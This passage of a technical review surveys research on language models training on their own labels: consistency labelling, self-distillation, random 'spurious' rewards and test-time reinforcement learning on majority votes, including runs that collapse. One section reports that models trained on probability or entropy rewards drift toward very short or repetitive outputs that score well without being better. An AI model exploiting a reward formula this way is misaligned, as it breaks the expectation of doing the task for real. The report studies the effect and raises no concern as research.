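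Enforcing consistency on training labels also has a practical advantage over enforcing it on test answers, because someone who wants a single claim judged may have no rival answers to compare it with. Rival answers are available during training, and the model can learn from the corrected labels to judge a claim without them.

### Larger datasets, leaked labels and failed reproductions

On the larger training sets of about 30,000 examples, the simple methods no longer matched fine-tuning on golden labels. Fine-tuning on golden labels improved with the extra data, but most of the simple methods did not, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse, but the extra data still gave no benefit.

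Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large fine-tuning runs teach the model something new instead of only eliciting what it learned in pretraining. We would expect this from the information argument, because thirty thousand golden labels can contain a lot of information that is missing from the pretrained model, while the right threshold is a single number however many examples there are.

The TruthfulQA results are weaker evidence for enforced consistency than the Alpaca and GSM8K results, because the follow-up kept the original consistency rule, which leaks information from the golden labels. Once the rule has grouped four answers, only two of their 16 possible labellings remain, so the grouping reveals three of the four bits of label information. The grouping could also help ICM indirectly, because four contradictory answers all labelled "True" are hard to predict from one another,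 which favours labelling them all "False".

When the team tried to reproduce ICM's results with its published code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other researchers described similar problems.

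The comparison between ICM and the simple methods is not quite like for like, because the ICM figures come from the original paper, whose prompts had the stray space that the follow-up removed. The simple methods are at least much faster. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-weight Llama model on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

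### Soft labels

In the threshold example, ordinary pseudo-labels would record "True" for all 100 claims and lose the ranking. Soft labels keep the ranking by recording a probability for every possible label, such as 90% "True" and 10% "False" for one claim and 60% and 40% for another. Training one model, the student, to match the soft labels of another, the teacher, is called knowledge distillation. In self-distillation, the teacher and the student have the same design.

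Like ordinary pseudo-labels, soft labels don't improve a student that only imitates an identical teacher. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) point this out for their own method in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. The student's training has to differ from imitation in some way.

### Self-distillation as smoothing

In one theory, the difference comes from regularisation. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) studies fitting a curve to noisy points. The learner picks the smoothest function whose average squared error on the training points is at most ε. That function's predictions at those points then replace the original labels, and the learner fits a new function to them.

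Mathematically, the labels are a sum of independent patterns, and each fit multiplies pattern k by

dₖ / (c + dₖ).

The number dₖ is large for smooth patterns, which the learner is set up to favour, and c depends on how much error the learner is allowed to make. Suppose c = 1, one smooth pattern has d = 9 and one jagged pattern has d = 1. A single fit keeps 90% of the smooth pattern and 50% of the jagged one. If c stayed the same, four fits would keep 66% of the smooth pattern and only 6% of the jagged one, which is more likely to be noise. c actually changes from round to round, but Mobahi and colleagues prove that patterns with small d still shrink faster.

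The smooth pattern shrinks too, so repeated self-distillation eventually does harm. Once the average squared label falls to ε or below, a function that is zero everywhere meets the error limit, and training produces that function. In an example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the first rounds improved the fit, later ones made it too flat, and after the fourth fit the solution collapsed to zero. If ε is zero, the first function fits its labels exactly and further rounds change nothing.

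The team saw the same rise and fall in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. Over more than ten rounds, accuracy on the original training labels dropped steadily, while accuracy on test images rose and then fell. Stopping ordinary training early, at the same training loss, did not give the same test accuracy.

In this account, self-distillation strengthens the learner's existing assumption that smoother functions are more likely to be right. It adds no information about the task. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) similarly describes the model's own predictions as a prior for the next stage of training.

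### What one network can learn from another

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the gain differently. Their theory concerns data with several "views", features that are each enough to identify a class. A car, for example, can be recognised by its wheels, headlights or windows. Once a network classifies most training images correctly by one feature, further training does little to teach it another. It memorises the remaining images instead, and fails on new images where the feature it learned is missing.

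In the simplest case, each class has two features. Of the images, 80% contain both features and the other 20% contain only one. A network learns one feature per class, and its random starting weights determine which. It therefore fails on half of the single-feature images, which gives an error of 10%. A second network with different starting weights learns the same feature for about half of the classes and the other feature for the rest.

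If the first network then trains on the second one's soft labels, it can learn the features it missed. Suppose a car's headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes. A teacher that recognises cats by their eyes might give the image a 10% probability of being a cat, and a student that recognises cats by their ears can match that figure only by learning about eyes. The correct label, "car", doesn't include this information. After training, the student can detect three quarters of all the features, both for half of the classes and one for the rest, and its error falls to about 5%.

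The gains in their experiments were smaller but clear. Self-distillation raised a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.7% to 73.1%. Averaging the outputs of ten networks gave 76.9%, which suggests that the networks had learned different features.

The two theories are hard to reconcile completely. Mobahi and colleagues' theorem applies to learners that combine a fixed set of features, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that self-distillation generally did not help such learners on the same photographs. So stronger regularisation probably does not fully explain why self-distillation helps real networks. But the multi-view theory does not explain why accuracy declines after many rounds, which the smoothing theory predicted.

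Neither theory transfers easily to language models that train on their own labels. In both, the teacher first learned from golden labels. Allen-Zhu and Li's mechanism also needs two networks with different starting weights, whereas a pretrained model usually learns from a copy of itself.

### Self-distillation in language models

A language model can still learn from a copy of itself if the copy's outputs are altered first. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered them by changing the sampling temperature and excluding the least probable tokens. A higher temperature makes the probabilities of different tokens more equal. Each model wrote one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems under these settings, and the team then fine-tuned it on its own solutions without checking whether any of them worked.

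All six models tested improved on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. One version of Qwen3, with 30 billion weights, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing the original model's temperature alone gave scores between 41.3% and 43.5%.

Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation based on the shape of the distribution at each token. At some points in a program, which they call locks, only one token is right, and any probability on other tokens is a chance to fail. If the right token has probability 0.98 at each of 50 locks, the model gets all of them right 36% of the time, compared with 95% if the probability is 0.999. At other points, which they call forks, several tokens begin reasonable solutions, and a model benefits from trying more than one.

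A single temperature has to be a compromise between locks and forks. Excluding improbable tokens before training leaves almost nothing but the right token at a lock, so the student learns to be nearly certain there. At a fork, several good options remain, and the student keeps them all. The student can then sample at a higher temperature without making as many mistakes at the locks.

This differs from sharpening a model's favourite answer, which reduces the variety of its answers. The share of problems that Qwen3 solved at least once in five attempts rose by 18.1 points, compared with 12.9 points for single attempts. But five attempts are too few to show that the original model could hardly have produced the new solutions.

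In the most surprising result, the researchers deliberately produced bad training data by sampling at a high temperature without excluding any tokens. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Fine-tuning on this data still raised the score to 48.1%, the best result from a range of checkpoints and temperatures, though neighbouring settings came within a point or two. This improvement is strong evidence that correct solutions in the training data are not the main source of the gain. The model was learning from the relative probabilities of tokens, which are still reflected in text that is mostly nonsense.

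The benefit may not extend to every task. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that self-distillation seemed to work well on a mathematics benchmark where the model's more probable answers tended to be correct, but had mixed results elsewhere. It is also unclear which form of label works best. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that language models learning from a teacher do better with a mixture of hard and soft labels than with either alone.

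Other methods called self-distillation make the teacher differ from the student by giving it more information. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), both are the same model, but the teacher's prompt includes a reference solution to the problem. The student writes an answer y to the question x, and training reduces the sum over its tokens of a divergence between the two sets of predictions. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) writes one version as

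Σₜ KL(student(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ teacher(· | x, c, y₍<t₎)),

where c is the additional context. When c is a correct solution, the method is a form of supervised learning, so its gains are not evidence that a model can improve on its own labels alone.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reproduced two self-distillation methods that show the teacher a reference solution, and found that they improved reasoning less than reported. Seeing the solution barely changed the teacher's predictions, so the student had little to learn from. The resulting updates to Qwen3 models often pointed away from the direction that would have improved performance on new problems.

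## Experiments: improvement under rewards that carry no information

A model that trains on its own answers usually gets some signal about which answers to prefer, such as a vote or a confidence score. Researchers can test how much that signal matters by replacing it with coin flips, so that a wrong answer is as likely to earn a reward as a right one. If accuracy still rises, the gain must come from the model's weights, the prompts or some bias in the training algorithm. This experiment is the reinforcement learning counterpart of putting random labels in a few-shot prompt.

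### Gains from coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

For example, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

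The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. True rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Rewarding only wrong answers added 24.1 points, but that reward carries information, because the researchers needed the answer key to identify the wrong answers.

Under random rewards, the penalised answers were right just as often as the rewarded ones, so the pushes towards and away from right answers should cancel out on average. The improvement therefore probably didn't happen because many of the rewarded answers happened to be right.

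The gains were much smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2025, a contest written after the models' training data ended, the rewards that did not use true answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly stayed level or got worse under these rewards, and Shao and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from Qwen models alone.

Other researchers have found no gain. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards, including one on code and one on mathematics. In both, learning stopped once the rewards no longer favoured right answers. The mathematics study used a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model, so even Qwen models do not always improve under such rewards.

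### Is clipping responsible?

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each update can move the model. Once a token's probability reaches a set multiple of its old value, usually 1.2, raising it further no longer improves the training objective. A token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 before it reaches the limit, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards are random. In their tests without clipping, random rewards did not reliably help, although some runs did well.

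In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite with the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. Clipping made the model more certain of its answers, but accuracy could rise whether certainty rose or fell.

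Later evidence also suggests that clipping isn't necessary for the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 random-reward runs in which no token reached the clipping limit, and five of those runs still gained more than ten points. Clipping may matter more for stability. One model that Chen and colleagues trained without clipping rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150.

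### Did the models remember the problems?

MATH-500 is old enough that Qwen's training data may have included its problems and answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests for this with partial-problem completion, in which a model sees only the beginning of a problem. If the beginning isn't enough to solve the problem, but the model still supplies the missing text and the right answer, it has probably seen the problem before. The paper found evidence of contamination in Qwen2.5. On newly generated arithmetic problems, true rewards still produced lasting gains, but random rewards did not.

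*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for memorisation inside the network. By altering the network's internal activity, the researchers found signs that the middle layers retrieve memorised answers and later layers adapt to them. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model went from wrong to right on it during training, which partly assumes what they wanted to show. They also saw smaller gains on LiveMathBench, which they tentatively attributed to answer format or dormant ability.

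Memorization probably explains some of the MATH-500 gain, but it can't explain every gain from random rewards. Mao and colleagues generated new word problems from templates, and some models, including a Qwen2.5 model, still improved greatly. Differences between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the earlier result on new arithmetic problems. Random rewards also produce gains so irregularly that a study with only a few runs could easily miss one.

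Testing a model on new problems rules out remembered answers, but the model may still be using methods it already knew. Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in common benchmark problems and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved them, which suggests that it had learned procedures as well as answers.

### Does a strong model simply suffer less?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. Suppose n of a model's G answers to a question are right. True rewards would give the right answers a total push, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

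n(G − n)/G.

Random rewards give them no push on average, so this is also the expected loss from coin flips. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for models that are mostly right, rewarding wrong answers contributes less to the loss than failing to reward right ones.

Their experiments broadly fit this. Ordinary Llama models got worse, but a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning improved. A smaller Qwen mathematics model did not make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little when trained on harder problems. The Llama result is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems, because both the original Llama model and the stronger one showed signs of contamination on MATH-500.

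The formula explains why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve. The loss is small for a strong model because it would have learned little from true rewards on those questions. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with two right answers out of 16 has the same expected loss as one with 14.

### A proof that the rewards contain no answers

Mao and colleagues prove that coin-flip rewards cannot tell a model which answers are right. Let R be the reward, C whether the response is correct, H the training history and X the question. Then

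I(R; C | H, X) = 0.

They also prove a stronger result, that the answer key has no effect on the whole training run. The proof compares two runs with the same starting weights and random draws but different answer keys. At the first step, both have the same question, sampled responses and coin flips, so they make the same update. The same argument applies at every later step, so the runs end with identical weights, even if one answer key is correct and the other is nonsense.

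The updates can still change the model. Mao and colleagues show that the basic update averages zero before the optimiser processes it, but that its spread depends on the model and the prompt. Training therefore resembles a random walk whose possible directions partly depend on the starting model and the prompt. This explains how the model can change a lot, but not why it would tend to improve.

The proof doesn't cover choices that people make afterwards. Picking the best of eight runs by test score can add as much as log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the answers, and even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one. Mao and colleagues also used 1,224 exploratory runs to help choose their training settings. The average result is therefore more informative than the best one.

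### Identical answers, different outcomes

If a model's current accuracy determined the effect of random rewards, two models trained on the same answers and rewards should improve about equally. Mao and colleagues tested this with two checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from OLMo-2-7B's training. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from early in mid-training, a later stage with more high-quality and task-focused text.

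Each checkpoint wrote answers to 500 arithmetic problems. Both checkpoints then trained on each set of answers, with the same coin-flip rewards and no clipping. The table covers 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set, tested on 200 other problems.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Runs gaining over 10 points | Best final accuracy |
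|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 3 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 2 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 6 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers, so the quality of the answers cannot be the whole explanation. But only one of six planned statistical comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, the later checkpoint changed more, in either direction, when trained on the earlier one's answers. The evidence that it improved more is weaker.

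The results also depend heavily on the scoring method. The earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another, and the scorer could take its number from the invented one. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the next "Question:", the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at only 14.5%. Training then lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the answers, and raised the later one's to 38.4% or 39.3%. By this measure, random rewards brought the later checkpoint nearly to the earlier one's starting level. Mao and colleagues had not validated the alternative scorer, but the reversal makes it hard to describe the later checkpoint as simply the more capable one.

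### Training on meaningless prompts

Mao and colleagues also tried five kinds of prompt on a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which started at 20.5%. Four kinds began with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer in a certain format. The fifth consisted only of random tokens. All tests used real arithmetic problems.

| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Runs gaining over 10 points | Runs ending at 5% or below | Best final accuracy |
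|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and real problems | 32 | 14.0% | 3 | 15 | 78.0% |
| Instruction and problems with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 2 | 6 | 55.5% |
| Instruction and unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3% | 2 | 1 | 86.5% |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 4 | 8 | 68.5% |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 0 | 0 | 23.0% |

The model could improve without seeing any meaningful problems in training, so structure in the unlabelled problems cannot explain those gains. The main remaining sources are the model's weights and the few words of instruction.

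The instruction made the model's scores change more but didn't raise them on average. With random tokens, half of the 32 runs changed by more than ten points when the prompt included the instruction, and none did without it. That difference is statistically clear, but the difference in successful runs, four against none, could be chance. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the instruction's effect, because the prompts without it also left out digits and words such as "solve" and "answer".

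Two other models, each run eight times per condition, showed a similar pattern. With the instruction and random tokens, Qwen2.5-7B gained more than ten points in four runs, and its average rose from about 44% to 51%. Llama-3.1-8B gained more than ten points in one run, but its average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%. Without the instruction, neither model gained more than ten points in any run.

### Three stages of training

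Mao and colleagues then trained each of 37 OLMo-2-7B checkpoints with true rewards in four runs and random rewards in eight. They describe three stages. A "dormant" model improves with neither kind of reward, a "receptive" one improves only with true rewards, and an "autodidactic" one can also improve with random rewards. The table shows their example of each stage.

| Stage | Point in training | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, true rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Random runs gaining over 10 points |
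|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 of 8 |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens (end of pretraining) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 | 0 of 8 |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 | 4 of 8 |

The last row shows the best case for random rewards. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points, averaged less than four, and exceeded ten at only three checkpoints. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 22 gained more than ten points, compared with six of 200 from pretraining checkpoints. Accuracy reached 50% at some point in 35 of the mid-training runs, but only 15 ended at that level, so continued training on random rewards often reversed the earlier gains.

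Large gains therefore become possible in the third stage, but models do not reliably improve. The final mid-training checkpoint lost 6.7 points on average. Starting accuracy also predicted the results poorly, since a checkpoint that started at 23.5% lost almost nine points while one that started at 11.5% gained about 20. This is hard to explain only by how many answers the model already gets right.

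Results on other tasks were weaker. On Python programming, only three of 32 mid-training runs gained more than ten points. On questions about where invented people lived, given a list of facts, 27 of 32 runs ended below their starting accuracy. Among other models, four of eight OLMo-3-7B runs late in mid-training succeeded, while the smaller SmolLM2 never improved substantially with random rewards.

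Mao and colleagues use these experiments to measure what they call reachability, the highest average performance that permitted training methods can achieve from a given model within a fixed budget:

reachability = max over permitted methods of E[performance after training].

Here E is the average over the randomness in training. If the permitted methods use no information about correctness, the mean result with random rewards is a lower bound on reachability, but the best single run is not.

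Models with the same score can differ in how much training can improve them. Two pretraining checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but four runs with true rewards raised the earlier one to an average of 5% and the later one to 31%. The later checkpoint had evidently learned something useful that did not yet show in its direct answers.

### Latent knowledge or a better answering habit?

The successful runs are strong evidence that models have abilities they don't reliably use, since neither coin flips nor random tokens could have taught them arithmetic. Even true rewards produced almost no improvement during the dormant stage, which suggests that models first have to learn something in pretraining. OLMo-2's mid-training data included school mathematics problems, which may be why larger gains began at that stage.

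But the unused ability may be arithmetic that the model could already do, hidden by the poor way it answered. At the end of its pretraining, OLMo-3-7B scored 15.5% on its whole output and 53% when only the text up to the end of its first answer counted. A model that learned only to stop after answering could gain more than 30 points without getting better at arithmetic. The successful OLMo-2 models had not learned to follow the instructions precisely either. Of the 15 mid-training runs that ended at 50% or higher, 11 scored zero when answers had to be in the requested format.

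Shao and colleagues identified a different habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In 65% of its responses, the model wrote Python code in its reasoning, though it couldn't run it. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy by about ten points, roughly half of the gain. This is a rough estimate, since the model may use code more often on easier problems.

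Changing the prompt gave similar gains without training. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points. The team's online post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen's score 19.4 points above its score with the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. The Python opening lowered one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so a habit such as using Python helps only if the model is good at it.

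A better habit still makes the model more useful, but calling it better reasoning overstates the gain. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned only a more reliable way of producing answers. They did not test this with pass@k.

Given these results, other claims of self-improvement should be tested against stronger baselines. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model said to reason better after reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a few-shot prompt. Training with random rewards is another useful baseline. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, so part of the 27-point gain that Zuo and colleagues got from majority-vote rewards on the same contest may not have depended on the votes being right.

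## Experiments: long training on the model's own votes and confidence

Unlike coin flips, a model's votes and confidence scores reflect which answers it favours, so training on them pushes the model in a consistent direction. For a while, this often raises accuracy about as much as true rewards do. When researchers kept training, most runs got worse.

### Can a model beat its own majority vote?

Zuo and colleagues call their method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the model trains on the test questions. The model votes again at every step, so a question's pseudo-label can change during training.

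A mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights was trained on AMC, a set of 83 contest problems. It then beat its original majority vote, taken over 16 responses, by more than 20 points.

He and colleagues give a similar comparison with 1,024 votes per problem, enough that extra votes made almost no difference. Before training, the vote scored 37.3% for the 1.5-billion-weight model and 50.8% for a 7-billion-weight one. After training, single answers scored 48.9% and 68.1%. The paper labels these results as AIME 2024, but they are almost certainly from AMC, because the trained scores are identical to the ones Zuo and colleagues report for AMC. Their AIME scores were 15.8% and 40.2%, which would put the larger model ten points below the vote.

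The claim that a model can beat its original vote doesn't depend on that table. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites another result from Zuo and colleagues, in which the larger model's original vote over 64 answers scored 66.4% on MATH-500 and its single answers scored higher after training.

Part of Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that the votes themselves improve during training, so later labels are better than the first ones.

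They also point to "lucky hits", which are correct rewards that come from a wrong label. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers also differed from the wrong label and so correctly received zero. The 92% figure makes the rewards look more useful than they are. Suppose 17 of 100 responses give the winning wrong answer, 5 give the right answer and 78 give various other wrong ones. Then 78% of the rewards are correct, but every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. Training discourages each right response exactly as much as each of the 78, so lucky hits can't teach the model the answer to that problem.

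Improvement on a problem has to come from training on other problems, and Wilson and colleagues measured their contribution. A problem's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model's weights, and training adds up the gradients of a whole batch. When Qwen3 models trained on batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many wrong labels push in the same direction.

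Suppose B gradients have typical length s and average alignment ρ, which is 0 if their directions are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The length of their sum is

s√(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

For one pretrained Qwen3 model, ρ under true rewards was about 0.022 on problems where the vote was right. The errors from voting were no more aligned than random rewards, so their ρ was effectively zero. With s = 1 and 256 problems, the aligned gradients add up to about 41 and the unaligned errors to 16. With 2,560 problems, the totals are about 383 and 51.

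On all five models tested, training on votes had the same estimated average direction as training on true answers, within the margin of error. In one model's first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but by a linear estimate the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true rewards did not change the direction, but reversing the same share by a single rule, which penalised the longest right responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, changed it.

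The comparison left out problems on which the model's responses were all right or all wrong, 92 of 256 in one batch. When every response is wrong, true rewards have no effect, but votes can still push the model toward a wrong answer. Over a full run, true rewards also produced better majority answers on new problems, so the two kinds of training were not equivalent despite their close match at each step.

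Learning to finish and format answers probably explains another part of the gain. Wang and colleagues used models that had already learned to follow instructions. After training, one of these solved about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its original vote had solved, and another solved nearly all of them. Both also solved some problems that the vote had missed, but neither beat its original vote by anything like the large margins that Zuo and colleagues found with pretrained models, whose original votes included many unfinished responses.

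### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained a pretrained Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using either majority votes among the model's own answers or the true answers as rewards. At first, training on votes worked as well as or better than training on true answers, as measured on three contests. Later, the vote-trained model's answers became more consistent with each other while its accuracy fell.

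The team varied four training settings, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The model collapsed sooner when it took more votes. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass. More votes make the label less dependent on chance, but they also speed up the sharpening.

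The team compared voting with four confidence rewards, which don't require short answers that a program can match.

| Reward | What earns a high score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from equal | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of all the token probabilities | Very short responses |
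| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. Multiplying the probabilities of ten tokens at 0.95 each gives 0.60, while a hundred tokens at 0.99 each give 0.37. The model can therefore get a higher reward with a shorter answer, even if it is less sure of each token. Averaging removes this advantage but rewards repetition, because a model that repeats a phrase soon assigns the next token a probability close to 1, and every such token raises the average.

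Wang and colleagues compared methods after a fixed amount of training, so they did not use true answers to pick the best point in each run. Across five models and six benchmarks, a reward based on low entropy led to collapse in 11 of 30 cases, and voting led to collapse in three. Some runs that did not count as collapses also had poor results. Voting lowered one small model's score on a set of 1,351 mathematics questions from 39.5% to 10.9%.

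A model's average accuracy can rise even as it gets worse at many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked three models on every problem in two benchmarks. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably, newly learned 0.7% and got worse on 21.6%. Lin and colleagues call the reported gains largely an illusion of learning, which goes too far. One Llama model got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, but they report that its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so its gains on the other problems must have outweighed its losses.

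A user without an answer key needs some way to tell when to stop training. He et al. define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on true answers. Checking whether a reward is correct requires true answers, although He et al. describe this test as needing none. Lin et al.'s "flip rate", the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, requires only the model's own responses. It tends to drop before accuracy does, but by then many wrong answers may already have become the majority.

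### Why the number of problems matters

He and colleagues also trained the model on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

The number of updates can't explain the difference, because it was the same in every run. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and fewer than 40 times in the set of 512. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057, about half what it was after training on 512 problems.

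Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more detailed explanation for the extreme form of collapse, in which a model gives the same answer to every problem. A slight bias toward small numbers, for example, can tip the vote on any problem where the model is undecided, and training on those votes strengthens the bias. Once the model is confident about a problem, the bias no longer affects the vote on it. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training, so the model stays undecided for longer and the bias has more time to grow.

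In Ding's simplified model, the bias grows by a factor of about

e^(λ²NG)

before the problems are settled. N is the number of problems, λ is how strongly the shared bias affects each one, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If λ²G were 0.01, the bias would grow less than fourfold with 128 problems but 167-fold with 512.

Ding tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But forecasts made from the network before training were no more accurate than predicting that every run would collapse.

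The theory helps explain why 512 isn't a universal limit. Wang and colleagues used voting to train five models on the 500 problems of MATH-500, and all five improved. If those models were more confident on these problems at the start than He and colleagues' model was on its training set, G would be smaller and the safe number of problems would be larger.

### Gains from wrong votes

He et al. did 25 training runs, each on a single problem, and the model's answer switched between right and wrong in only three of them. Training on a wrong majority answer should therefore usually make that answer permanent.

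To test an extreme case, the team chose 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won a vote among 64 of the model's answers, with more than 40% of the votes. During training, the labels came from new votes among eight answers. One or two labels were right at a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. The model became more confident in its wrong answers to these problems, yet it improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

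A model can therefore improve on problems it didn't train on without correct pseudo-labels, so higher test accuracy is weaker evidence that the labels were accurate. Label accuracy still matters, because the model learned wrong answers to all or nearly all of its training problems, and true rewards did better in longer runs.

Training on wrong votes could still have helped the model. A response that reaches a popular wrong answer has at least finished and stated its answer in a readable form, and many of its steps may be sound. Rewarding it over responses that ramble or give stray answers could strengthen habits that help elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, because the gradients from wrong votes still shared a direction with those from true answers. But Wilson and colleagues also warn that errors can build up when a model sees the same problems repeatedly.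 Here the model saw the same 32 problems at every step, so their theory doesn't clearly predict the gain.

The votes may also have contributed very little, since random rewards can improve some Qwen models. Training on the same 32 problems with coin-flip rewards would be a useful control.

### Sampling error and wrong majorities

Wang and colleagues' distinction between unlucky samples and persistently wrong majorities becomes exact for questions with two possible answers. Let V be the chance that a vote of m responses disagrees with the answer the model favours. If each response is right with probability q, then

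V ≤ e^(−2m(q − ½)²).

The label is wrong with probability V when the model favours the right answer, and with probability 1 − V when it favours the wrong one. In the second case, extra votes make the label more likely to be wrong.

| Chance that one response is right | 16 votes | 32 votes | 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Label wrong at most 28% of the time | At most 8% | At most 0.6% |
| 30% | Label wrong at least 72% of the time | At least 92% | At least 99.4% |

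Over many questions, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of questions on which the model favours a wrong answer, and these questions can't be identified from the agreement rate. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, almost none of its labels were right at any point, but the share of responses that agreed with the vote rose to nearly 100%. Its accuracy fell from an already low 0.8% to zero.

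Chance matters most at the start of training. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied multiple-choice questions on which two answers begin almost level, so that a few lucky votes can decide which one training reinforces. In the simplest version of their theory,

P(runner-up wins) = P(Y > gap / (σ√η)),

where Y is a standard normal variable, the gap is the favourite's initial lead in log-odds, σ measures the noise in the votes and η is the size of each training step. If the gap is half of σ√η, the runner-up wins 31% of the time. If it is twice σ√η, the runner-up wins only 2% of the time. Smaller steps therefore protect the initial favourite, whether or not it is right. In real networks, training on the less popular answers also shifts the gap between the leaders, and the full theory corrects for this.

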